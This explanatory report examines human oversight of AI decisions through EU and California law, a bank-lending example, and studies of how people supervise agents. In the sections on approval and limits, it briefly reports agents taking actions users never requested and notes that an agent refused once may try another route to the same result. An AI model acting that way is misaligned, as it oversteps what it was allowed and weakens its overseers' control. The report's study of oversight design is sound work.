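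Another amendment weakened a duty that applies to AI systems at every level of risk. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The stricter requirement for competent overseers still applies to high-risk systems. But most office work, such as summarising reports or drafting letters, isn't high-risk, and for that work the general duty was the Act's main requirement relating to reviewers' competence.

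Some regulated products may also be exempt from part of Article 14. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product-safety law gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases. The Act's main regime no longer covers machinery, and the Commission must instead add similar requirements to the machinery rules. This could spare manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, provided the product rules cover oversight as well as mechanical safety.

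### Credit scores and the GDPR

A European rule already covers the bank's loan decisions, before the one due in December 2027 takes effect. Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

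Article 22's requirement for a human decision has three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the first and third exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention after the automated decision, put forward their point of view and contest the decision.

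The word "solely" seems to make Article 22 easy to avoid, and Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes it as a long-standing concern. It was tested in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

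The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects someone. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score, and no person took part in that calculation. The German court had found that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the effect was significant. Because the score played "a determining role", the Court of Justice held that producing it was itself an automated decision.

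The CJEU also considered what would happen if only the bank's final refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies whether or not anybody complains.

The ruling applies less clearly to a bank that runs its own lending agent. The bank has the information itself or can demand it from the developer, so the argument about the gap in protection is weaker. The rest of the reasoning still seems to apply. If analysts accept nearly every refusal that the agent recommends, the recommendation plays a determining role even though an analyst signs the letter. European data protection authorities had already warned in 2018 guidance that token human involvement doesn't take a decision outside Article 22, and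 that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The European Commission has proposed relaxing the rule by moving away from the general ban and making automated decisions easier, according to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. A later compromise draft in the Council appeared to drop the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March by the digital rights network EDRi. The Commission's proposal is separate from the regulation that amended the AI Act, although both belong to the Digital Omnibus package.

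Review on request can correct more errors per review than checking every decision. Suppose the bank decides 10,000 applications a year automatically and gets 100 wrong, including 50 refusals of people who should have had a loan. Of the 3,000 applicants it refuses, 300 ask for a human review, including 20 of the 50 who were wrongly refused. They bring payslips and explanations that the agent never saw, so the reviewer corrects 60% of these 20 mistakes, or 12. That is one correction for every 25 reviews. If analysts instead checked all 10,000 decisions and stopped 19% of errors, as in the earlier example of nominal control, they would make 19 corrections, or one for every 526 reviews.

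But 30 people in this example never complain, perhaps because they assume the bank is right or don't know they can object. The 50 people who received loans they can't afford have no reason to complain either. A right to review therefore helps confident and well-informed applicants most. The bank could help the others by explaining the right in the refusal letter and making a request as easy as replying to it.

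### Firing and discipline in California

California's SB 947 requires human involvement before a decision about a worker, rather than after it. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. The law covers any *automated decision system*, meaning software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement in ways that materially affect people. Calculators, databases and spam filters don't count.

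An employer may not rely "solely" on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) states the basic idea in its title. The table applies the rule to a bank that uses software to rate its call-centre staff. The legal conclusions are a reading of the text, since no court has interpreted it.

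| What happens | Likely status under SB 947 |
|---|---|
| The software sends the dismissal letter itself | Illegal, because the bank relies solely on it |
| A manager clicks "approve" without opening the file | Illegal, because nobody has corroborated the decision |
| A manager compares the rating with recorded calls and agrees with it | Legal, if the bank also gives the required notice |
| A manager acts on complaints from customers and glances at the rating | Legal without a notice, if the bank can prove that it did not rely primarily on the rating |

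The worker must receive the notice with the decision. It must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, confirm that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, and name someone the worker can contact. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used. A call-centre employee could discover that the software had counted a week of sick leave as missed calls.

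The weakest point is what counts as corroboration. A reviewer may use personnel files, witness interviews or examples of the employee's work, but may also use the same data that produced the output. Suppose the software rates an employee as slow because it has logged long calls. A manager who checks the log has confirmed that the calls were long, but not that the employee is slow, because the employee may get the hardest customers. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's reading of an image as independent of their own. A California Assembly committee analysis described the bill as requiring "independent corroboration", but the final wording doesn't require independence.

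Its strongest point may be the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This burden suits the employer better because it can keep records, while an employee could hardly prove what a manager was thinking. The rule also gives a cautious employer a reason to carry out and document a proper review in doubtful cases.

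The penalty is modest, at $500 per violation. If a proper review takes three hours at $60 an hour, it costs $180, so an employer who thought only about the penalty would skip the review unless the chance of having to pay was above 36%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees when the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor sues, so a large employer that ignored the law would risk far more than $500. Unions can agree to waive the law in a collective agreement that protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way.

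SB 947 is a second attempt at SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. SB 7 would also have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, and would have forbidden them to use it to punish people for unionising or to infer their religion, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Rules on Firing, Disciplining Workers Passed in California* (2025) reports. Newsom agreed that such systems could do harm, but objected to the bill's broad restrictions and to notification duties that would have applied to even harmless tools. SB 947 requires a notice only after a decision that relied primarily on such a system, whereas SB 7 would have made employers warn workers before introducing one.

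Under the narrower law, an employer can still let software alone decide whom to hire, who gets the better shifts and how much to pay, as long as it breaks no other law. For some of these decisions, many California employers must also follow rules from the state's privacy agency. Those rules define human involvement more precisely than SB 947 does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

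The laws signed that day also protect the judgement of doctors and other licensed staff when AI tools help with patient care. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes the package as limiting how far the technology may override, monitor and dismiss workers. The health provisions resemble AB 2575, a bill sponsored by the state's nurses' union. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version, AB 2575 would stop an employer from punishing a health worker just for overriding a clinical tool, or just for relying on it. It would also stop a hospital or developer from escaping liability for a harmful tool by arguing that the nurse should have overruled it. National Nurses United (2026) presents this as protection against scapegoating, and it addresses the problem Elish calls a moral crumple zone. SB 947 has no equivalent protection for the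 managers who corroborate dismissals.

KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that hospitals, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill, objecting that its definition of AI was too broad and could include tools that are already regulated and widely used. The concern is reasonable, because if the law covers an alarm that has warned nurses about low blood pressure for twenty years, a hospital has to spend time on a tool whose faults everybody knows. AB 1979, a separate bill that lawmakers sent to Newsom, is stricter and reserves work for people. It would prohibit clinics from letting AI independently perform any clinical function that the law assigns to a licensed professional, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026).

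### What "solely" and "primarily" leave open

Both words concern how much of a decision the machine makes, and firms can change that share with little practical effect. A rule against relying solely on software is the easier of the two to get around, because any real human contribution might satisfy it. SCHUFA's lenders, for example, could have asked a clerk to confirm every refusal. This is why the Court of Justice considered how much the score influenced the final decision as well as who issued it.

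"Primarily" covers more cases, but SB 947 doesn't define it. Suppose an employer ranks its staff for dismissal by a score that is 40% software rating, 40% manager's rating and 20% attendance. The employer could argue that it didn't rely primarily on the software, because 60% of the score comes from elsewhere. But if managers give nearly everyone four out of five and hardly anybody misses work, those parts are about the same for everyone, and the software rating largely determines the ranking. A court that looked only at the percentages would miss that the employer had relied almost entirely on the software to decide whom to dismiss.

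Software can also determine which cases people review. Suppose it monitors 1,000 employees and flags 20 for possible misconduct. Managers investigate all 20 thoroughly and dismiss ten. A person made every dismissal on good evidence, so the employer has a strong argument that it did not rely primarily on the software. But nobody investigated the other 980, because the software did not flag them. If the software flags part-time workers too readily, more of them will lose their jobs for misconduct that goes unnoticed in their full-time colleagues, even if every investigation is fair.

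How often people overrule the machine is also a poor measure of reliance for a regulator to use, because a low rate can mean either careless reviewers or a good system. Suppose one bank's agent gets 1% of 10,000 decisions wrong and the reviewers catch every error. They overrule it 100 times. If a second bank's agent gets 5% wrong and the reviewers catch only 19% of the errors, they overrule it 95 times. The two banks have nearly the same override rate, but the second sends out 405 wrong decisions and the first sends out none. As AI improves, even the most careful reviewers will agree with it in almost all cases, so a regulator who treated a low rate as proof of automation would penalise a bank for buying a better agent.

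The regulator needs to know how many errors the reviewers missed to tell the two banks apart, but neither SB 947 nor Article 22 requires anyone to find that out.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems respectable?

Ben Green (2022), a researcher on algorithms and public policy, makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and much of the evidence on reviewers supports this view. Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight when governments use algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand meaningful human input.

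Green thinks the rules also do harm, because they legitimise systems that an agency should not use at all. An agency can answer doubts about a flawed algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, which reassures the public and lets the agency go ahead. When something goes wrong, the front-line official takes the blame, although the people who chose the algorithm had far more control over it.

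Green would reverse the order by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for that kind of decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. This would move the burden from the individual official to the institution, which has the time and money to run tests.

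Defenders of oversight rules can reply that these rules are rarely the only safeguard. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have risk management, good data and accuracy, and Article 14 directs oversight in particular at the risks that remain after those measures. A provider therefore can't lawfully sell an inaccurate credit-scoring system just because a person will check its results. This answers Green's objection only if regulators enforce the other requirements as seriously as the oversight requirement, which is the easiest to display.

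Human review can also be valuable when it doesn't improve accuracy, because an applicant who contests a refusal reaches someone who can explain and change it. But this is a much stronger argument for a right to review after a decision than for requiring a person to approve every decision.

Who is right depends heavily on what would happen without the rule. If an agency would otherwise have abandoned a bad algorithm, the promise of human oversight has done harm. If it would have used the algorithm without review, even a reviewer who stops one error in five is an improvement. So Green's argument is strongest for controversial public uses, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, where opposition could plausibly stop the project, and weaker for a private bank, which would probably automate its lending as soon as the law allowed.

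Green's proposal also has a drawback. While an agency gathers evidence about an algorithm, officials go on deciding without it, and usually nobody asks for proof that they decide well. If officials get 5% of 10,000 cases a year wrong and the algorithm would get 1% wrong, a year's delay causes 400 avoidable errors. A legislature could reduce this harm by demanding the same evidence about officials as about algorithms, and by allowing a limited trial, as Utah did with prescriptions. If SB 947 followed Green's approach, an employer would have to show how often its reviewers reject wrong recommendations, in addition to confirming in a notice that a person reviewed the dismissal.

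## How can a system give people the control they need?

The law mostly lets organisations decide where in a process to put people. Having one person approve the AI's output at the end is simple, but that person's control easily becomes nominal. A better design starts with the separate decisions in the work, because a person may need full authority over one decision and have nothing useful to add to another.

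### A design procedure

An organisation can work through five steps:

1. Divide the work into decisions. "Assess a loan" is too broad, because it includes deciding which documents to request, how likely a default is, whether to lend and when to pay out.
2. For each decision, write down what an error costs and who bears it, how long somebody has to reverse it, what the law demands, who will answer for it, and what workers and affected people want to keep.
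3. Assign execution, approval, veto and final authority separately.
4. Choose how each person will exercise control, and work out what that costs.
5. Check that each person can really do it. If not, give them more time or power, or stop holding them responsible.

A decision that needs approval waits for a person, while one that is subject to a veto goes ahead unless a person stops it, as on the ten-level automation scale. Final authority is the right to settle disagreements, reopen a case and overrule whoever approved it.

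Legal duties come first, then reversibility. Making everyone wait for a check is rarely justified if a mistake can easily be corrected later, but somebody has to catch irreversible mistakes beforehand. For the remaining decisions, the review formula shows whether a human check is worthwhile. People's wishes, such as whether they want a veto or want to keep doing the work, then help determine who gets which role.

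### Approval before action

Requiring approval gives a person the most direct control, but every case has to wait and reviewers get used to saying yes. Coding agents provide the best usage data because they ask permission to run commands or change files many times a day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

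Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when it runs longer, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval doesn't work. But he points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims.

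Human approval worked better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. Fatigue can't explain the whole difference from Anthropic's result, since Anthropic's testers did badly even early on. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and supervising the agent was their only task.

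Yan had another group set standing rules in advance. For spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had personally approved nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went through. They still felt about as much in control as the others did, so an employer can't tell whether reviewers have control from how much control they feel. The comparison has two weaknesses. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, and some people may have been happy with an action they had not requested, such as a call to confirm their flight.

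People may engage more with fewer, larger questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual actions. Some may reject a plan just to improve it, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch more dangers. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) examined where to place checks within a long task. When a check reveals a problem, the user has to find the error, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, 81% preferred checks along the way to a single check at the end, and tasks with checks along the way took 13.54% less time.

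A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's own model, shows how far apart the checks should be. Let c be the time a check takes, r the time needed to redo a step, and p the chance that a step goes wrong. Checking every m steps then costs about c/m + p·r·m/2 per step. The second term is the work to redo, since an error happens on average halfway between two checks. The total is lowest when

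m = √(2c / (p·r))

If a check takes two minutes, redoing a step takes one minute and 1% of steps go wrong, the user should check every 20 steps. If the error rate falls to 0.25%, the best interval is 40 steps. Cutting the agent's error rate to a quarter therefore only halves the number of checks.

The formula applies only to work that somebody can redo, so a step that nobody can undo needs its own check just before it. Such steps seem rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of nearly a million agent actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would need approval for about four. An AI model classified the actions, and nearly half were in software engineering, so the share could be much higher elsewhere.

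### Samples and escalation

Reviewing a sample of cases costs far less than approving all of them, but it corrects very few mistakes. If the bank's agent has an error rate of 1%, it makes about 100 errors in 10,000 loans. Analysts who check 500 of those loans and notice 60% of the errors in them find about three. This review costs €10,000 and warns the bank if the agent gets worse. If a software update raised the error rate to 4%, the analysts would find about twelve errors in a sample of the same size.

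The bank can also use samples to test its reviewers. It could put known errors into some of the files, as Anthropic did, to measure how many the reviewers miss. It would have to remove those files before they affected any applicant. It should also warn staff that it runs such tests, since they could reasonably resent secret ones.

Under escalation, the agent handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. However, escalation doesn't catch mistakes the agent is confident about. Yan built software that sorted an agent's tools by what they do, such as deleting or spending, so that a user's rules could block them. In a simulation, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to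 the user reduced this only to 11%, and raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. An organisation that uses escalation therefore also needs to check a random sample of the confident cases.

People can still answer an escalated case carelessly. A third group in Yan's experiment decided only on the actions that an AI model had escalated to them. The model escalated all seven unrequested actions, and people approved 46% of them. The requests described each action but didn't recommend an answer. Explaining why the model had escalated an action might have helped, though the experiment didn't test this.

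### Limits, delays and adjustable autonomy

Technical limits restrain an agent without anyone having to watch it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company runs its coding agent, Codex, in a sandbox that determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. The agent works freely inside the sandbox but needs approval for anything outside it. Users seem to like such limits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% were more willing to grant a request if the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment, but 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

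Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. OpenAI reports that users frustrated by overly tight limits switch to a mode that gives the agent full access. Among Claude Code users, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A bank should therefore not let the analyst who uses the lending agent remove the agent's limits.

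An automated reviewer can reduce the frustration of being interrupted. In one set of figures from OpenAI, 720 actions outside the sandbox would otherwise have interrupted the user. The reviewer rejected seven of them, and the agent stopped to ask a person in only three cases.

A delay before an action takes effect gives people time to veto it. The bank could hold every payout until the next morning. The applicant would wait a day longer, and the delay would help only if somebody checked the pending payouts in the meantime. A delay doesn't help once the agent has emailed an applicant's bank statements to a stranger, because nobody can undo the disclosure.

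*Adjustable autonomy* means that users can change how much an agent does alone. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes an approver level, at which users can specify when the agent has to ask for approval. More experienced users tend to give agents more freedom. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also be attempting harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions.

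Fatigue could explain some repeated approvals. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of practitioners interrupted, redirected or stopped agents when necessary, but 33.6% admitted becoming less careful about permission requests. One interviewee complained about having to click something "every 10 seconds". Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. If software offers to stop asking after an analyst accepts twenty recommendations in a row, it may be rewarding inattention. They also suggest letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach, since an agent told only "no" may try another route to the same result.

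Anthropic argues from its data that laws should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The experiments with approval mostly support this. But Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance than in programming, where people can test code by running it. Watching an agent and stepping in is a weaker safeguard if the person can't easily see that something is wrong.

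An appeal to a person, like the review on request in the earlier GDPR example, uses human time efficiently but misses people who never complain. The reviewer should not have made the original decision and must be able to change it, not just explain it.

### What makes a reviewer's control real?

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To notice a problem, overseers must have the relevant information, detect the important signs in it, and interpret them correctly. To act on the problem, they need the skill and authority to intervene, and the circumstances must allow it. A bank can check these conditions without asking reviewers how they feel about their work.

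| What the reviewer needs | How the bank can check |
|---|---|
| Time | Divide the reviewer's working hours by the number of cases, and compare the result with how long a careful check takes |
| Information | See whether she can open the original documents as well as the agent's summary |
| Skill | Have her assess some files from scratch, and insert known errors into others |
| Authority to refuse without penalty | Find out what happened after the last ten refusals, both to the cases and to the people who refused |

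Besides systemic oversight, the framework by Gaube and colleagues has a real-time layer, in which people correct individual outputs, and a compliance layer, in which they enforce laws and contracts. People working in different layers have to communicate. An analyst who notices that the agent has misread three seasonal contracts can correct those loans, but has to report the error to the developer because only the developer can fix the agent.

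The framework includes a template for recording who monitors what, who can intervene and how. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it showed that two people shared the oversight and might both feel that it wasn't their responsibility. The trials tested only whether the template was usable, so they don't show whether people who use it catch more errors.

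Reviewers also have to want to do the job well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 computer scientists and psychologists who had experience of marking students' work. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI's marking of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient, and some felt frustrated, bored or useless. One participant enjoyed the task more by looking for students the AI had wrongly failed.

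The participants then designed their own screens on paper. One idea was to show the AI's overall marking policy. Two of the four groups deliberately left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, because the buttons would encourage people to start marking again. The screen therefore affects what people think their job is. A bank should leave out the "accept" button when it wants an analyst to look for patterns, but keep it when she decides the case herself.

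Faas and colleagues connected the workshops to SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery and autonomy, connects them with others, and keeps demands tolerable. The researchers derived 12 design considerations, such as giving reviewers varied cases, showing them what their corrections changed, and letting them choose how to check. Some of these considerations conflict. For example, participants wanted to discuss marks with a friendly AI colleague, but people who like the AI may trust it too much. The workshops were small and nobody tested the designs, so the workshops are better evidence of what makes oversight unpleasant than of what makes it accurate.

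### Should automation wait until it can do the whole task?

Some researchers doubt that people should supervise a nearly automatic system at all. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose the *cliff-edge principle*. They argue that designers should hold automation back, even if the technology could do more, until it can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and then hand the task over in one step. Until then, people do the task and the technology gives them information. For example, the sensors that let a car keep its distance automatically could instead warn the driver that the gap is closing.

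The principle addresses Bainbridge's problem that operators are out of practice when they have to take over. Young and Stanton make an exception for automating parts of a task that need little conscious thought or are beyond human ability, such as stability control in cars.

One argument against waiting for perfect reliability is that some models suggest introducing automated cars early could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, even if the cars were only slightly safer than human drivers. Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may leave out accidents that happen because drivers stop paying attention. That is a good answer for cars that still need a driver, but not for fully self-driving cars that make a few mistakes. Humans aren't perfectly reliable either, so a bank that waited for a perfect agent could spend years relying on analysts who make more errors than the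 agent it already has.

The principle is most convincing when a person has to take over within seconds. Partial automation is much less dangerous when the system can wait safely. For example, a lending agent that can't read a payslip can leave the application until the morning, which gives the analyst time to understand it. A driverless taxi that meets something it can't handle can often stop and ask a remote worker for help.

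A sensible compromise is to apply the principle to each kind of decision instead of the whole job, and to require the agent to do better than people, not to be perfect. The bank could hand over ordinary loans completely and keep analysts fully involved in the difficult ones, so that nobody has to half-supervise both. It could still automate gradually by handing over one more kind of loan at a time. This fits the evidence from radiology that it is often better to give a case either to a person or to the AI than to both. The weakness is that the agent may misclassify a loan. If it fails to recognise that an applicant is self-employed, for example, no analyst sees the application, which is another reason to check a random sample.

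### The bank's lending from start to finish

Suppose the bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year. Of these, 1,000 come from self-employed people, another 300 are for large sums, and the remaining 8,700 are ordinary. The illustrative costs and error rates are the same as before. A proper review takes half an hour and costs €20.

The first decision is the lending rule, including how much weight to give to a wrongful refusal. A lending committee should make this decision because a mistake affects every applicant and the choice depends on judgement as well as prediction. The agent can calculate the effects of different limits, but it should have no technical means of changing the limit.

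At the other extreme, the agent can collect documents on its own. If it asks for the wrong payslip, the applicant will probably notice and somebody can correct the mistake in minutes.

Analysts should assess the self-employed applicants, since each of those reviews gains €47.44. They should also review the large loans, which have an error rate of only 0.4%, because an error costs €20,000 and each review gains €18.04. In both groups, the analyst should make her own estimate before she sees the agent's, so that she doesn't look for reasons to agree with it. If the two estimates differ enough to change the decision, a senior analyst decides.

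Less human control is better for the 8,700 ordinary loans. Nobody should have to approve them individually, but analysts should check a random 5%. The bank loses €25.16 on each review, so reviewing them all would cost about €219,000 a year. It would also take 4,350 hours that analysts could otherwise spend on the difficult cases.

Some applicants will still want a person to assess them, and the bank can offer this when they apply. If the bank relies on explicit consent to automate the decision under the GDPR, offering this choice also makes that consent more genuine. If neither consent nor another exception applies, the law requires a person to make the decision, regardless of the arithmetic.

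Every refusal should give the main reasons and tell applicants that they can reply to reach a second analyst. If 300 applicants reply, the bank needs 2,035 human reviews a year, including the sample and the difficult cases. These take about 1,020 hours, compared with 5,000 for reviewing every application once. Requests for a human assessment at the start would add to that total.

The payment software should pay only if the account and amount match the signed contract, and should hold the money until the next morning. Only people should decide whether to repossess a home.

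The head of lending can stop the agent and reopen any case, and she answers for giving analysts enough time.

| Step | Who does it | Who approves or can veto | Who has final authority | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the lending rule | Risk manager, with calculations from the agent | Lending committee approves | Lending committee | Head of lending |
| Collecting documents | Agent | Nobody | Head of lending | Head of lending |
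| Deciding ordinary loans | Agent | Nobody beforehand; analysts check a random 5% afterwards | Head of lending | Head of lending |
| Deciding self-employed and large loans | Analyst and agent, separately | Analyst approves | Senior analyst | Analyst for her assessment, senior analyst for disputed cases |
| Paying out | Payment software | Payments officer can veto until the next morning | Head of payments | Head of payments |
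| Reviewing a refusal on request | Second analyst | Nobody | Second analyst | Second analyst |
| Watching for patterns of error | Senior analyst | Senior analyst can pause the agent | Head of lending | Head of lending |
| Seeking to repossess a home | Collections officer | Senior collections officer approves | Head of lending, subject to the courts | Head of lending |

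## Who should set the level of human control, and when should it change?

The bank in the lending example chose its level of human control by itself. Its analysts might have asked for more reviews, its applicants might have asked for lower interest rates, and voters might have wanted a person to approve every loan. Each group knows something the others don't, but each also has an economic reason to choose badly.

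An employer pays for both the AI and the reviewers, so it has good reason to look for the cheapest arrangement that works. That arrangement can be a bad choice overall when other people bear some of the harm. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models one such case. People learn a job by doing it, and AI learns from records of what people did. Using AI makes workers more productive now but may slow their learning, and it makes the shared records less useful for training. Because the users don't bear that damage, they use AI more than is good for the economy as a whole. In Cai's simulated economy, workers split into a skilled group and a low-skilled group that depends entirely on AI. The workers in this model decide for themselves how much to use AI, but a bank that ordered its analysts to use an agent would also overlook part of the harm, because other banks would share the loss of expertise.

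Workers often know best which records are wrong and which exceptions matter. They may also defend a review because their salary depends on it. An analyst whose reviews of ordinary loans lose the bank €25.16 each has a strong incentive to believe the reviews are essential. Losing her job would harm her, but that is as much a reason to offer severance pay or retraining as to keep the reviews.

Customers see the results of a service but not how the firm produces it. A borrower can compare interest rates but can't tell whether an analyst read the loan file or only signed it, so competition favours banks that charge less, even if their analysts only sign.

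Voters can protect people who have no bargaining power, such as applicants whom every bank refuses. But the voters might not be the ones who pay for that protection. In the earlier example, reviewing every loan at an error rate of 1% cost €17.90 more per loan than it saved. Borrowers would probably pay most of that through higher interest, while voters who aren't borrowing could support mandatory review without paying anything.

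### Five ways to settle it

| Who decides | Whose interests count most | Who may lose out | How easily the decision changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | The employer's | Workers and customers with few alternatives | Within days |
| Employer and union | The employer's and current staff's | Customers, job-seekers, workers without a union | When the contract comes up for renewal |
| Customers, by choosing | Those who can compare and pay | Poorer customers, bystanders | Continuously |
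| A professional body | Its members' | Clients who could manage with cheaper help | When the body revises its standards |
| A legislature | Voters' and organised groups' | Whoever pays for the rule | Often only after years |

Letting customers choose is the least intrusive solution where it works. The bank could offer a human decision for an extra €30, and applicants who thought it was worth more than that would pay. But they would need proof that a person had read their file, and those who most needed a sympathetic hearing might be unable to afford the fee. Choice also fails when the risk falls on strangers, as when a company sends its goods by driverless truck and other road users have no say in the decision.

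Professional bodies understand the work and can revise their standards without waiting for legislation. But a standard that requires a member's signature also creates work for members, so outsiders should ask what the signature adds.

Even management decisions depend on people other than the executives who announce them. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain and showed each one a two-minute video, chosen at random from three. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. The displacement video reduced managers' intentions to adopt or promote AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, and about two-thirds of its viewers scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity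 video had no significant effect on average, probably because most managers already thought well of AI.

The displacement video also made these managers less inclined to maintain or expand their teams, by 0.2 standard deviations, so they weren't simply defending their staff. They seem to have become cautious about change in general. Merritt and colleagues measured intentions straight after the video, so the effect might not last until a manager has a real budget to spend. Still, the experiment fits Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. Executives can order a bank to adopt an agent, but branch managers can delay it or keep more human control than the executives intended.

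### Who owns what workers know?

The balance of power between workers and employers also depends on who controls the data that AI learns from. Employers increasingly record how people do their jobs, and developers can use these records to train AI to do similar work. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) argues that workers who understand this have reason to hold back what they know.

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* summarises the March 2026 version of Cullen and colleagues' paper, which includes an experiment with 971 people. Half watched a video explaining that developers can train AI on records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The others watched a similar video that didn't mention this. Cullen and colleagues then offered everyone $10 for their past survey data. Of those told about the training, 41%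 refused, compared with 25% of the others. Turning down $10 for survey answers is very different from hiding expertise from an employer, and some people may have refused to protect their privacy rather than their careers.

Workers in the survey preferred individual ownership, which would let each worker sell or withhold their own data. An abstract of *Labor as Capital* warns that this could leave all workers worse off. Suppose the bank needs the records of only one of its ten analysts to train an agent that will save it €100,000. Once the agent exists, each analyst loses €5,000 in future pay because the bank needs her less. An analyst who sells her records for €6,000 gains €1,000 overall, but her nine colleagues lose €45,000 between them. If she thinks one of them will sell anyway, she can expect to lose the €5,000 whatever she does, so she may as well sell for as little as €100.

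If the ten analysts bargained together, they would ask for at least €50,000, and the bank would pay up to €100,000. The bank would still get its agent, and the analysts would share the gain. Cullen and colleagues conclude that collective ownership gives the best result in their model. In practice, the bank might buy an agent that another bank's analysts had trained, leaving its own analysts with little to sell. A union would then have to bargain across the whole industry, and borrowers might worry about a deal between all the banks and all their staff.

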